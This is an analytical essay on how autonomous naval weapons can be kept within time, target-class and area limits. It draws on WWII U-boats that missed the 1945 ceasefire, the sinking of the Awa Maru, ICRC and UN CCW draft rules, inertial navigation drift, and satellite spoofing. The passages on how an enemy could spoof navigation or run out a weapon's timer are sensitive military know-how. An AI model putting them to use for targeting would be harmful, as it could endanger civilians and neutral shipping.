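Fuel limits how long some weapons can search and attack, even if nobody sets a time limit. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches an area for enemy radars and attacks those it finds. Observers widely consider it an autonomous weapon, according to Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, whereas most makers of such munitions say that an operator must approve each attack. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes an endurance of up to nine hours for the Harpy NG version. That includes the flight to the search area, so a two-hour flight leaves up to seven hours for the search, and no attack can come more than nine hours after launch.

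A fuel limit is very reliable, since no software error or false signal can extend it. But Harpy's designers chose its nine-hour endurance to make the weapon useful, and the information a commander relies on at launch may go out of date sooner. In nine hours a 15-knot freighter covers 135 nautical miles, so a ship that was far outside the search area at launch could be underneath the Harpy before the weapon's fuel runs out. A commander who wants a shorter limit has to set one separately.

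An uncrewed surface vessel uses little fuel if it drifts while it waits, so fuel may not limit it for weeks. Three weeks is 56 times as long as a Harpy's longest flight. If the vessel's rules of engagement had a 2% chance of changing each day, there would be a 35% chance that they had changed in that time. When fuel is not a limit, the only effective time limit is the one set in the software. The commander will be tempted to set a long one, because a short limit could leave the vessel idle after it had spent four days getting into position.

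A short time limit is less wasteful for a vessel than for a munition that nobody can recover, because the vessel can keep collecting information after its permission to attack ends. A mine depends on self-neutralization to enforce such a limit, a built-in process that makes it harmless after a set time or event.

### The submarines that missed the ceasefire

On the evening of May 4, 1945, Admiral Karl Dönitz, Germany's head of state after Hitler's suicide, ordered German ships and submarines at sea to stop fighting from eight the next morning. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic* describes the order as a gesture of good faith while he negotiated a surrender. The submarine U-2336 had left Norway on May 1. At 10:40 pm on May 7, the day before the war in Europe officially ended, it torpedoed the British merchant ship *Avondale Park* and the Norwegian merchant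 ship *Sneland I* in a convoy in the Firth of Forth in Scotland. Nine men died, as The Courier's *VE Day 75th anniversary* recounts.

The submarine's commander, Emil Klusmeier, said he had never received the order. Scottish Shipwrecks' *Avondale Park* leaves open whether he missed it or ignored it because this was his only chance of a successful attack, and *DS Sneland I*, a Norwegian memorial page by Minnehallen, also treats the matter as uncertain. The sources also disagree about the deadline. Scottish Shipwrecks puts it at midnight on May 7 and the first hit at 11:03 pm, which would mean Klusmeier attacked while he was still allowed to. It probably confuses the deadline with the general surrender, which Germany signed early on May 7 and which took effect the following day.

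Klusmeier's account is plausible. U-2326, a boat of the same type, was in the same waters that week, and its commander reported that it was almost impossible to receive anything by radio, either submerged or on the surface (U-boat Archive, *Rough Report of U-2326's Operation from 19th/27th April*). He first heard of the surrender on May 10. He had sunk nothing, so he had less need of an excuse than Klusmeier did.

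U-853 sank the American collier *Black Point* off Rhode Island on May 5, killing 12 men. The next morning US forces sank U-881 as it moved in to attack an aircraft carrier, and all 54 of its crew died. The Naval History and Heritage Command thinks both boats probably missed the order.

U-2336 had been at sea for six days when it attacked the two merchant ships, so a five-day limit counted from departure would have saved them. U-853 sank the *Black Point* 71 days after leaving Norway, and a limit that short would have expired long before the submarine reached America. Ending a submarine's permission to attack after 48 hours without a message would have stopped U-2336 if it had heard nothing since Dönitz sent his order. It might not have stopped U-853, which attacked within about a day of the order. The same rule would also have stopped an attack while the war was still on. U-2326 received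 no radio messages on its April patrol and fired its torpedoes, both of which missed, four days after leaving port.

A commander can't set a time limit to match a ceasefire that nobody has arranged yet. If the ceasefire comes at a random moment during a 72-hour permission to attack, the weapon will stay dangerous for another 36 hours on average and 72 at worst. Ships may also be less careful after a ceasefire. According to Scottish Shipwrecks, British underwater detection equipment picked up U-2336 as it approached, but the British ignored the signal because Germany had already signed the surrender. A time limit still lets a government work out when its last weapon's permission will end. The government can then delay the ceasefire until that hour or warn the other side about the weapons still at sea.

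### What a crew can notice

The crew of U-2326 had other ways to learn that the war was over. On its April patrol the boat had recorded about 180 depth-charge explosions in roughly a day. By the evening of May 9 the commander had heard no explosions and no radio messages, and he decided to head towards Norway, hoping for better reception. He may have taken the quiet to mean only that there was nothing nearby to attack. Shortly after midnight he heard on Norwegian radio that Germany had surrendered. When a large convoy passed about two hours later, he let it go, though he wasn't sure the report was true.

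An autonomous weapon limited only by time would have attacked that convoy despite the surrender, unless its time had run out.

Still, crews are not a reliable safeguard. On the morning of May 9, after the surrender had taken effect, the same commander had gone looking for a convoy, and he spared one of its escorts only because it was too close for a shot. The Naval History and Heritage Command also reports that U-530 attacked convoys without success before and after the surrender was announced. The captain of U-234 thought the news was an Allied trick until he contacted another U-boat commander, who confirmed it.

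People acting on old orders may have caused similar trouble in 2026. Asked about attacks on Gulf Arab states, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that what had happened in Oman "was not our choice" and that military units had become isolated and were following general instructions given to them in advance (Arab Times, *Iran’s military units are acting independently*, 2026). Araghchi had an obvious reason to disown an attack on a country that had been acting as an intermediary for Iran, so his explanation is weak evidence about what the units knew.

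Designers could give a weapon some of the clues a crew has. For instance, it could listen to public radio and hold fire if several stations reported a ceasefire. But an enemy could then stop it from attacking by faking those broadcasts. U-234's captain dealt with the risk of fake broadcasts by asking someone he trusted, which a weapon cut off from communications can't do.

### Whether the delay is anything new

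Some critics regard the delay before an attack as itself a loss of control. Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions put more time and distance between human judgement and the use of force when they fly over wider areas for longer. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, illustrates the general idea with an archer. A skilled archer senses the wind and shoots during a lull. After that, the archer's control depends on how long the arrow takes to land and what could affect it on the way. An arrow lands within seconds, but weeks may pass before an uncrewed vessel attacks.

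The usual reply is that weapons have always had a gap between release and strike. A torpedo runs for minutes, and a mine may wait for months. Devitt observes that for most of these weapons' history, people have accepted unforeseen harm after launch as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired had done the best they could with what they knew.

This reply works well for torpedoes and short-range missiles, because most of the relevant facts won't change in a few minutes. A person has usually also chosen the ship, so the main uncertainty is whether the weapon will hit it. The reply is weaker for the anti-ship Tomahawk, which in the Navy's 1980s simulation hit a different ship far more often than the intended one. It fails for a vessel that meets a ship four days after launch if nobody knew about that ship when the vessel left, even if the commander did everything possible with the knowledge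 available.

Mines are a harder case for the critics, because they wait for months and nobody chooses their individual targets. But states have put conditions on that delay, such as the one-hour limit on free-floating mines. Navies can also warn ships about an anchored mine, because it stays in one place. Mines are therefore a better precedent for strict time limits than for letting a mobile weapon attack indefinitely.

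Jensen would question how much the age of the human judgement matters. He argues that the law requires a certain analysis before an attack but doesn't require a human to carry it out, and that weapons may one day do it at least as well as people. If a vessel could repeat the analysis when it met a target, an old human judgement about the surrounding ships would matter less, though someone would still have to inform the vessel that the war had ended.

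### Waiting out the timer

An enemy who knows the time limit can wait for it to expire. If a vessel may attack for 24 hours after it arrives, and the enemy sees it arrive, enemy warships can stay in port for a day and then sail past it. If the time limit runs from last contact, the enemy can start the countdown by jamming the vessel's communications. With a 24-hour limit, a day of successful jamming would leave every vessel it cut off unable to attack.

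Waiting can hurt the enemy, though. If radar crews switch off for nine hours to outlast a Harpy, their air defences lose those radars for that time, which may be all the attacker wanted. Likewise, a fleet that stays in port for a day can't interfere with a landing that day. An enemy with no urgent need to move loses much less by waiting.

The commander can keep the limit secret and vary it. If permissions last anywhere from 24 to 72 hours, with every length equally likely, the average is 48 hours, but an enemy who wants to be certain that a permission has expired has to wait for 72. The commander has to accept that some attacks will come near the end of a 72-hour permission, when the orders will be older still by the length of the transit if the clock starts on arrival. A second vessel could take over when the first one's permission ends, but after a 100-hour transit its orders would already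 be more than four days old.

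## Limiting which types of ship may be attacked

If a ferry enters an autonomous weapon's permitted area during the weapon's permitted hours, the limit on target class is the ferry's main protection. This limit starts as a few words in an order, such as "enemy landing ships". Planners and lawyers match the words to a legal category, and engineers turn the category into a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a sign of its target class. At sea, the weapon compares its sensor data with the profile. Part of what the commander meant can be lost at each step.

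### From "enemy landing ships" to a sensor match

A commander who orders attacks on "landing ships" to stop an invasion probably means the ships bringing troops ashore. Taken literally, the term also covers a landing ship taking wounded soldiers home and leaves out a car ferry full of tanks. A human captain would probably understand the commander's intent, but an autonomous weapon can only apply other people's interpretation of the term.

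A landing ship may be attacked only if it is a military objective, since the law has no separate category for landing ships. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The San Remo Manual applies the same test at sea. An enemy navy's landing ship will normally meet this test, but planners who write the order days ahead can't know the circumstances at the time of attack, so they have to assume that the ship will still meet it.

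Engineers have to define the target by something a sensor can measure, such as a ship's length, its outline on an infrared camera, or the signals from its own radar. "Enemy" is the hardest term to define this way, because nationality is a legal tie between a ship and a state. Thailand's navy operates the *Chang*, an export version of China's Type 071 landing ship. A profile built from the hull of a Type 071 would also fit the *Chang*, even if Thailand were neutral. A flag or hull number could show the ship's nationality at close range in daylight, but most radars can't detect either.

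*Target profiles* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, treats the things that fit a weapon's target profile and the things its user intends to hit as two overlapping sets. Its simplest example is a landmine. A mine that explodes under more than 10 kilograms will kill a soldier, but also a child. If it needs 150 kilograms, people on foot won't set it off, but a farmer's truck will, just as an army truck would. A narrower profile puts fewer bystanders at risk but misses more of the intended targets. At sea, engineers could write a profile that requires both a landing ship's outline and signals from a naval radar. This would exclude most merchant ships, but an enemy crew could stop their ship from fitting the profile by switching the radar off.

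Better sensors can't correct a mistake in the target profile or in the legal assumption behind it, although people tend to give sensor errors the most attention. Suppose that 20 ships in an area fit the profile exactly. Eighteen are enemy landing ships that the weapon may lawfully attack, one has surrendered, and one belongs to a neutral navy. With perfect sensors, the weapon would accept all 20 as targets, and 10% of them would be ships it must not attack. If the sensors miss one matching ship in ten, the weapon will accept 18 on average, and the share it must not attack will still be 10%. Sensors can also wrongly accept ships that don't fit the profile, and this additional problem grows with the amount of other traffic.

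The chain also raises the question of who checks the target. In Sari's (2026) account, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a person chooses a category of target and the machine finds a member of it. Commanders have a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty concerns the actual ship, so a commander can't fully discharge it when activating the weapon, because nobody yet knows which ship will be attacked. If so, the software has to do some of the verifying, and it can verify only what the target profile contains. It might be able to identify a ship as a Type 071, but it couldn't establish whose ship it is or whether the crew has surrendered unless someone had found a way to include those facts in the profile.

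### Nature, use, purpose and location

A warship is a military objective by nature because it is inherently military. A ferry carrying soldiers is one by use. A ferry that the navy has booked to load tanks tomorrow may already be one by purpose, meaning its intended future use. An empty barge could be one by location if the enemy has moored it across a channel to keep attackers out.

Class limits work best for objects that are military by nature, because ships built for war usually look different from ships built for trade. A ship can also be a military target because of its use or purpose, but these depend on what it is carrying or what someone plans to do with it, and neither has much effect on a radar return. For an object that matters because of its location, the commander would do better to specify the object and its position.

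| Ship | Legal position | How well a class limit handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship | Military objective by nature | Well, unless it has surrendered |
| Naval auxiliary, such as a supply ship under the navy's exclusive control | Lawful target under the San Remo Manual | Fairly well if it has a distinctive naval design, badly if it is a converted merchant ship |
| Enemy merchant ship carrying troops | Lawful target because of its use | Badly, since the troops are out of sight |
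| Armed fishing craft | Small coastal fishing boats are exempt from attack, but lose the exemption if they take part in the fighting | Badly, since a few weapons hardly change the boat's appearance |
| Coast guard vessel | Depends on its state's law and on what it is doing | Badly, especially if the navy uses the same hull |
| Hospital ship | Protected while it keeps to its medical role | Fairly well with a good camera, badly with radar alone |
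| Neutral warship of the enemy's design | Not a lawful target unless the neutral state's forces join in the fighting | Very badly |

Limiting a weapon to one type of warship does not protect friendly ships of the same type. Both sides in the Falklands War had Type 42 destroyers, because Britain had sold the design to Argentina. The British painted black stripes on theirs so that their own forces could tell them apart. The stripes worked for people looking at the ships, but a target profile based on the destroyer's radar return would have matched either side's.

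Coast guards differ in their military status. The US Coast Guard is by law one of the country's armed forces, while Japanese law forbids Japan's coast guard to organize or train as a military force. China's coast guard comes under the central military command and has taken over corvettes from the navy. A commander who permits attacks on "corvettes" needs to decide beforehand whether to include those ships, because the weapon will probably not distinguish them from the navy's corvettes.

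A class limit can also list ships that the weapon must not attack. This suits hospital ships, because states must give the other side a hospital ship's name and description at least ten days before using it. Planners can load those descriptions into a weapon before launch. But the US hospital ships *Mercy* and *Comfort* are converted oil tankers and still look much like tankers on radar. Their white paint and red crosses help a weapon identify them only if it has a camera and visibility is reasonable. A transponder signal would help in the dark, but only if the designers trusted a signal that any ship could copy. The list would also omit any hospital ship that a state announced after the weapon had lost contact with its operators.

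### When status changes and appearance does not

A correctly identified warship can still be an unlawful target. Once it has surrendered, nobody may attack it, even though its hull, engines and guns have not changed. If the commander set the target class as "enemy warships", an attack on the surrendered ship would be unlawful, but it would not count as a wrong engagement, because the ship belongs to that class and the weapon stayed within its limits.

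It is hard to write a target profile that recognises surrender. A crew might signal it by hauling down the flag, stopping the engines, showing lights at night or taking to the boats, and no single signal is compulsory. Even a white flag is ambiguous. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2025), France and Belgium are among the states that read it as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a request to talk.

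A warship that has lost its engines hasn't surrendered, and its crew may be repairing them or still firing, so attacking it is usually lawful. But if it is burning, abandoned and sinking, destroying it may no longer offer any military advantage, which the second condition in the definition requires. A weapon could measure the ship's speed and perhaps detect the fire, but it would have much more trouble judging whether sinking the ship would still offer an advantage.

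Designers could program the weapon not to attack any ship that stops. That would save many surrendering crews, but it would also give every enemy captain an easy, legal way to avoid an attack, because the law forbids a crew to fake surrender but not to stop the engines.

Rescues are harder still, because the rescuing ship may be a lawful target while the people in the water are protected. In September 1942 the German submarine U-156 sank the British troopship *Laconia*, discovered Italian prisoners of war among the survivors, and began picking people up. An American bomber attacked the submarine while it had survivors on deck, lifeboats in tow and a Red Cross flag on display. The crew had reported this to their base, which ordered the attack anyway. Better target recognition would not have changed the outcome, because the dispute was over how the rescue affected the submarine's status. Anyone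 who limits a weapon in advance to certain classes of ship has to settle such disputes without knowing the facts of the case.

### The *Awa Maru*

Governments can also change a ship's status by agreement. In early 1945 the United States guaranteed the *Awa Maru*, a large Japanese ship, safe passage to Southeast Asia and back so that it could take relief supplies to Allied prisoners there. The ship was marked with white crosses and had lights to show them at night. By the end of March it was on its way back to Japan with about 2,000 people aboard and a cargo that included rubber and tin.

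On the night of April 1, in thick fog in the Taiwan Strait, the American submarine *Queenfish* detected the ship by radar. The ship was moving fast, and it gave a small radar return because its heavy load made it sit low in the water. The submarine's captain, Commander Charles Elliott Loughlin, took it for a destroyer and fired four torpedoes without seeing it. All four hit. The *Queenfish* picked up the only survivor, who told the crew the ship's name.

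Loughlin had read an order to let the *Awa Maru* pass, but the order gave no route. By most accounts, his boat had also received earlier messages that gave the route, but nobody had shown them to him. A court-martial convicted him of negligence, and his punishment was a letter of admonition.

The radar mistake resembles one that an autonomous weapon could make. Speed and the size of a radar return served as a crude target profile for a destroyer, and a heavily loaded merchant ship happened to fit it. Modern radars can often measure a ship's length and outline, so a weapon built today might well have avoided that mistake. A rule requiring a clear camera image would also have prevented the attack, but it would stop the weapon from attacking any real destroyer in fog.

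Recognizing the *Awa Maru* as a merchant ship would not have been enough to save it. American submarines had been sinking Japanese merchant ships without warning since December 1941, so a class limit written to match their orders would have permitted the attack. An agreement between governments protected the ship on this one voyage. A weapon could have respected that agreement only if someone had given it the ship's name, route and dates, and if it could match them to the contact on its radar. A weapon that had been out of communication since before the agreement could not have known about it. Even getting the message to the weapon might not have been enough, since Loughlin was in communication and had been told about the ship, and the system still failed.

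### The ICRC's case for "by nature"

The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. It argues that a commander who activates such a weapon has to judge in advance every strike it could make across the whole area and period. This is realistic only for targets whose legal status is unlikely to change before the strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while that use lasts.

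Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would also reduce the risk of hitting civilians by mistake. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect an enemy submarine by its sonar signature and shape, whereas one designed to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC adds that militaries already use most autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, so the restriction would largely preserve current practice.

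There is a strong case at sea for limiting targets to types of ship whose military status is stable, because a troopship can become an ordinary ferry again by unloading at a pier. But restricting a weapon to warships would not protect a warship that has surrendered or a neutral one of the same design. It is also unclear which ships are military by nature. The ICRC gives warships as an example, but a navy's chartered tanker might be military by nature or only by use, and states would probably draw that line to suit their own fleets.

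### What happened to the restriction in the UN drafts

Since 2024 a UN group of government experts has worked on draft rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. According to a briefing for delegates by Article 36 (2025), a paragraph in the November 2024 draft restricted the use of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. Article 36 understood the paragraph as a response to the danger of weapons that target people.

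The ICRC lists paragraph 6D(iv) of the May 2025 draft and paragraph 7E of the December draft as other versions of the restriction, but the December wording is different. Paragraph 7E of the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) would have states confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". "Military objects" is not the established legal term. It could mean objects with a military character, which would be close to the ICRC's reading. It could also be loose wording for military objectives of every kind, in which case it would permit an attack on a requisitioned ferry and add nothing to existing law.

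The next full draft report, dated July 7, 2026 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2026), left out the restriction. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) said that the removal and the lack of a ban on targeting people would "significantly undermine" the text. It asked states to add a paragraph limiting these weapons' targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC still urged states to adopt the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

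If "military objects" meant military objectives of any kind, the December wording had already removed the substance of the restriction, eight months before the ICRC complained about the July draft. The change of wording matters most for ships in the middle of the table above, such as a ferry carrying troops, which would probably fail the "by nature" test but could pass the December one. An enemy frigate would qualify under every version, and an ordinary passenger ferry would not qualify under any.

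The group's final session ended on September 4 with a report adopted by consensus. According to the United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC asked again at that session for the paragraph on limiting types of target to specify which types. Otherwise, a state could satisfy the paragraph by choosing a very broad class. Israel and Canada disputed that the listed measures were obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances. In their view, even an explicit reference to military objectives by nature would have been only something for states to consider.

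### Invasion fleets with civilian ships

Naval planners have a serious objection to the ICRC's restriction, because an invasion fleet may rely heavily on civilian ships, and a weapon that can't attack them may fail to stop the fleet. Britain sent around 50 merchant ships to the Falklands in 1982, including the liners *Canberra* and *Queen Elizabeth 2* as troop transports. Chinese forces have practised landing operations with civilian car ferries, which can carry large numbers of military vehicles.

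Suppose an invasion fleet has 20 naval landing ships and 30 ferries carrying troops, while 10 ferries of the same types are carrying only civilians nearby. A weapon restricted to naval landing ships could attack at most 20 of the fleet's 50 ships, and an enemy who knew about this limit would have a reason to move more troops onto ferries. If planners widened the target profile to include ferries, the weapon could attack all 50 ships, but 10 of the 40 ferries that fitted the profile would have only civilians aboard.

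The ICRC would probably answer with its example of the requisitioned vehicle. A ferry is a target while it carries troops, and a profile based on its hull can't show whether it is carrying them now. The restriction would rule out only an attack by a weapon that selected the ferry itself. A crewed submarine or an aircraft whose crew had identified the ship could still sink it. This is a good answer as long as the defender has such forces within reach. If jamming has cut off communication with the uncrewed vessels and the crewed ships are elsewhere, following the restriction would mean letting the ferries land, and some governments facing invasion would refuse to accept that.

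Planners could try to describe the ferry's behaviour in the target profile. Under the San Remo Manual, an enemy merchant ship sailing in convoy with enemy warships is a lawful target, and a weapon can measure whether a ship is keeping formation with them. A profile that required a ferry to keep its position among landing ships, close to the invasion beach, would exclude most ordinary traffic, so it seems a much better limit than "ferries". However, a ship evacuating civilians under escort could still fit the profile, and a troop-carrying ferry that fell behind with engine trouble would not.

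Another option is for a person to pick out the individual ferries before launch. At the September session, states discussed a definition of autonomous weapons that would exclude weapons sent against targets a person had already specified. Bangladesh wanted the wording "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each ship rather than name a category, according to the United Nations' transcript. Ireland worried that the exclusion would be a loophole, because the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. The assessment loses little reliability when a missile is fired at ferries that a drone has just filmed loading tanks. But after a four-day transit, the same ferries may have landed their tanks and gone back to carrying passengers.

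## Making a weapon obey its limits without contact or satellite navigation

To obey area and time limits, a weapon out of contact has to measure its own position and the time. If its navigation is 20 nautical miles off, the boundary of its permitted area is off by the same distance, and a ship that the commander meant to protect may be inside. When the permission to attack ends, there is a different problem because the vessel and its explosives are still afloat.

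### The check before each attack

Navies do not publish the software that enforces these limits, but any version of it has to carry out roughly these steps before an attack:

1. Estimate the vessel's own position and how wrong that estimate could be.
2. Estimate the target's position by adding the radar's range and bearing to the vessel's own position.
3. Test whether both positions lie inside the boundary by more than a safety margin.
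4. Test whether the permission to attack will still be in force when the missile arrives.
5. Permit the attack if every test passes, and refuse it if any test fails or any reading is missing.

The margin for the target has to cover the error in the vessel's own position, the error in the radar measurement, and the distance the target could travel before the missile hits. For example, a vessel's position could be wrong by 5 nautical miles when its radar detects a ship 12 nautical miles away. A bearing error of one degree would shift the ship's estimated position by about 0.2 nautical miles. A missile flying at 480 knots would take a minute and a half to reach the ship, which could travel half a nautical mile in that time at 20 knots. Together these give a margin of 5.7 nautical miles, so the software permits an attack if the ship appears to be 7 nautical miles inside the boundary but blocks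 it if the ship appears to be only 5 inside.

Nearly all of that margin comes from the vessel's uncertainty about its own position. A better radar would hardly reduce it.

The time limit is much easier to enforce. A good quartz clock drifts by less than a second a day, so after a four-month patrol it would be wrong by two minutes at most. Ordinary mistakes are more dangerous than drift. If a planner in Oman writes an expiry time of 18:00 local time and the software reads it as 18:00 universal time, the permission will last four hours too long. A computer could also restart after a power failure with the wrong date, so the software should treat a missing or implausible time as a failed test.

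### How inertial drift shrinks the box

Without satellite signals, a vessel can still navigate with inertial sensors. Accelerometers measure changes in its speed, gyroscopes measure how it turns, and a computer adds up these changes from a known starting point. Nobody can jam this method because it uses no outside signal, but small errors accumulate. One nautical mile is a sixtieth of a degree on the earth's surface, so a gyroscope that drifts by a hundredth of a degree an hour adds roughly 0.6 nautical miles of position error every hour.

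Suppose the error can grow by up to 1 nautical mile an hour, and the commander has drawn a box 60 nautical miles on a side. To be sure that every attack over 24 hours falls inside it, the commander has to take 24 nautical miles off each side. That leaves a box of 12 by 12, which is 144 square nautical miles out of 3,600, or 4%. After 30 hours there is nothing left. In general, if the error grows at a rate d, the last reliable position fix was t hours ago, and the box has sides of length L, the usable share of the area is:

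(1 − 2dt/L)²

Drift depends heavily on the quality of the equipment. The drift rates below, apart from the worked example, are typical of manufacturers' figures. The French firm Exail, for instance, rates one of its naval units at one nautical mile of drift in 72 hours.

| Inertial unit | Drift | Share of the 60-mile box left after 24 hours | Time until none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small unit for a short-range munition | 10 nautical miles an hour or more | None | 3 hours or less |
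| Worked example | 1 nautical mile an hour | 4% | 30 hours |
| Military aircraft unit | About 0.8 nautical miles an hour | 13% | 38 hours |
| High-grade ship unit | 1 nautical mile in 72 hours | 98% | About 90 days |

On the 100-hour transit described earlier, an aircraft unit without any correction could be 80 nautical miles off by the time the vessel arrived, so the vessel could not safely attack anywhere in its box. With the ship unit, the error would be about 1.4 nautical miles. A navy that saves money on this component may therefore get a vessel whose software either rules out every attack or uses too small a margin.

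The aircraft figure is usually a median, so the real error exceeds it half the time. A planner who wants 95% confidence has to roughly double the rate, and the box then disappears after 18 hours instead of 38.

A commander can use more of the box with the same equipment by letting the margin grow during the mission. In the worked example, a margin fixed at 24 nautical miles leaves 4% of the box usable from the start. A margin that begins at zero and grows by 1 nautical mile an hour leaves an average of 41% usable over the same 24 hours, with no added risk of an attack outside the boundary. Other friendly forces would find it harder to keep track of a permitted area that changes every hour, but they could treat the whole original box as dangerous.

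Drawing a larger box to make up for the margin defeats the purpose unless the commander has checked that an attack in the added water would also be acceptable, because navigation error could put an attack anywhere in it.

### Correcting the drift

A vessel near land can reduce its position error to a few hundred metres by comparing the coastline on its radar with a chart. However, the radar transmission may reveal the vessel, and the open ocean has no coastline to compare.

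Star sights work far from land and transmit nothing. A navigator with a sextant can usually fix a position to within a mile or two, and an automatic star tracker can do better, but only under a clear sky. The tracker also needs an accurate measurement of the vertical, which is difficult on a small boat rolling in a swell. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the vertical moves the calculated position by one nautical mile.

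A vessel can also measure the depth of the water along its track and match the profile to a map of the seabed. This works well over ridges and steep slopes but poorly over a flat bottom, where every track has much the same depth profile. Surveyors have mapped only about a quarter of the world's seabed in detail, although navies have better maps of some waters than they publish.

The simplest correction is a brief satellite fix. A vessel that has lost its radio link may still have satellite navigation, because distance or a broken relay can cut off messages without affecting the navigation signals, and the vessel can receive those signals without transmitting. In the worked example, a good fix every six hours would keep the error below 6 nautical miles, so the box would never shrink below 48 by 48 nautical miles, or 64% of its original area. Near a defended coast, though, an enemy may well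 jam both the radio link and the navigation signals or, worse, send false navigation signals.

### False satellite signals

Jamming leaves a receiver with no position, which the software can detect. In spoofing, an enemy transmits convincing imitations of satellite signals, causing the receiver to calculate a wrong position.

If false signals make a vessel calculate that it is 20 nautical miles west of its true position, it will also place every radar contact 20 nautical miles too far west. The area in which it attacks will therefore shift 20 nautical miles east. If the commander's box is 60 nautical miles wide from east to west, a third of the shifted area will lie outside it. Every attack will still pass the boundary test, and the vessel's log will record each one as inside the box.

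In 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys sent false satellite navigation signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The team's transmitter first matched the real signals, then gradually overpowered them and moved the calculated position to one side. The crew steered to correct an error that didn't exist, and no alarm sounded. A cruder case followed in June 2017, when at least 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk received positions that put them at an airport. Any captain or software could easily detect such a jump.

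A slow shift is much harder to detect. Software can compare the satellite position with the inertial one and reject any difference that drift could not explain. But if the inertial unit can drift by 1 nautical mile an hour, an enemy can move the false position at just under that rate without failing the test, and shift the box by almost 24 nautical miles in a day. With the high-grade ship unit, the enemy could shift it by only a third of a nautical mile in that time. A good inertial unit therefore protects against spoofing as well as drift, provided that the software keeps one inertial estimate that satellite fixes never correct. Otherwise each false fix moves the position that the software uses to test the next one.

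Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, though an enemy can record real ones and rebroadcast them after a delay. Satellite signals also carry the time. If a misleading signal set the weapon's clock back by a day, its permission to attack would last a day longer. A rule that rejects any clock correction of more than a few seconds should prevent this, with almost no drawbacks.

When two sources of position disagree and the software can't establish which is right, the cautious rule is to refuse all attacks. This gives the enemy another way to disarm the vessel, by spoofing one source so that the two disagree. Refusing is still probably the right choice near shipping lanes, since the vessel could otherwise attack in an area that nobody has chosen.

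### What the vessel does when its permission ends

A weapon's explosives should become harmless when its permission to attack ends, even if the vessel is damaged. This is harder than switching off the permission in software. A fuze that needs power to stay armed will become safe when the battery dies, whereas one that needs power to disarm may stay dangerous for years. Some modern mines already have disarming functions. According to *From technology to law*, an article on the legal status of sea drones, operators can reportedly activate and deactivate Turkey's Malaman mine remotely, and it also has a self-neutralization mechanism.

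The hull is a separate problem, and none of the options for it is cheap.

| Action at expiry | Main advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The navy keeps the vessel and the data it has recorded | Needs reserve fuel, a working engine and good navigation; an enemy may follow it home |
| Drift disarmed | Works even after an engine failure, and the navy may recover the vessel | Collisions with other ships; capture of its weapons, software and target profiles |
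| Scuttle | In deep water, an enemy will have trouble recovering anything | Loss of the vessel; fuel and explosives end up in the sea |
| Self-destruct | Destroys secrets quickly | May kill people nearby; leaves debris; a false trigger wastes the vessel |

Returning home is the obvious choice for an expensive vessel, but it must reserve enough fuel for the whole trip. A vessel that drifts in a 1-knot current will move 168 nautical miles in a week and may enter a neutral state's waters. It sits low in the water, is easy to miss on radar, and is unlit unless it has lights that work without main power.

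Capture is a realistic danger. Nasu and Letts recount how the Chinese navy seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea in 2016 while a US government ship nearby was recovering it. An armed vessel adrift with nobody watching would be easier to take and worth more. An enemy that obtained its target profile could work out how to change its own ships so that they no longer matched it.

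Self-destruction would solve that problem but is the most dangerous option for anyone alongside. Fishermen who find an abandoned boat may tow it in, and they cannot know that it has a timer. The vessel could first check for nearby ships and sound a warning, but the check would use the same sensors that may have failed. It would be reasonable for the vessel to return if possible, otherwise to disarm and scuttle itself in deep water, and to use explosives only when it is demonstrably alone.

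Whatever mechanism the navy chooses, it will sometimes fail. A 1996 protocol on land mines allows up to 10% of certain anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, but a backup must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines still works after 120 days. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. If a navy sent out 200 armed vessels and each had a 1% chance of failing to disarm, it should expect two to remain dangerous. If the chance were one in 1,000, probably none would.

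### What the 1907 convention requires

States faced a simpler version of this problem after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which both sides used many contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1 of the resulting treaty, *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), contains three rules. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its target.

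The one-hour limit starts when control ends. In a summary of mine law, Chatham House, a London policy institute, instead starts the hour when the mine enters the water. The two versions set nearly the same deadline for a mine that a crew pushes off a deck, but the deadlines are three days apart for a vessel that an operator steers for three days before losing the link.

The convention sets no fixed life for a mine that stays on its anchor. States that lay such mines promise to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". If they stop watching the mines, they promise to announce the danger areas as soon as military needs permit. After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines. States without suitable mechanisms promised to convert their mines "as soon as possible", which allowed them to delay. According to Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying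 of automatic submarine contact mines*, the treaty record kept by the Dutch government, the Ottoman delegation would not promise even that, because it declined to commit itself to improvements "not yet universally known".

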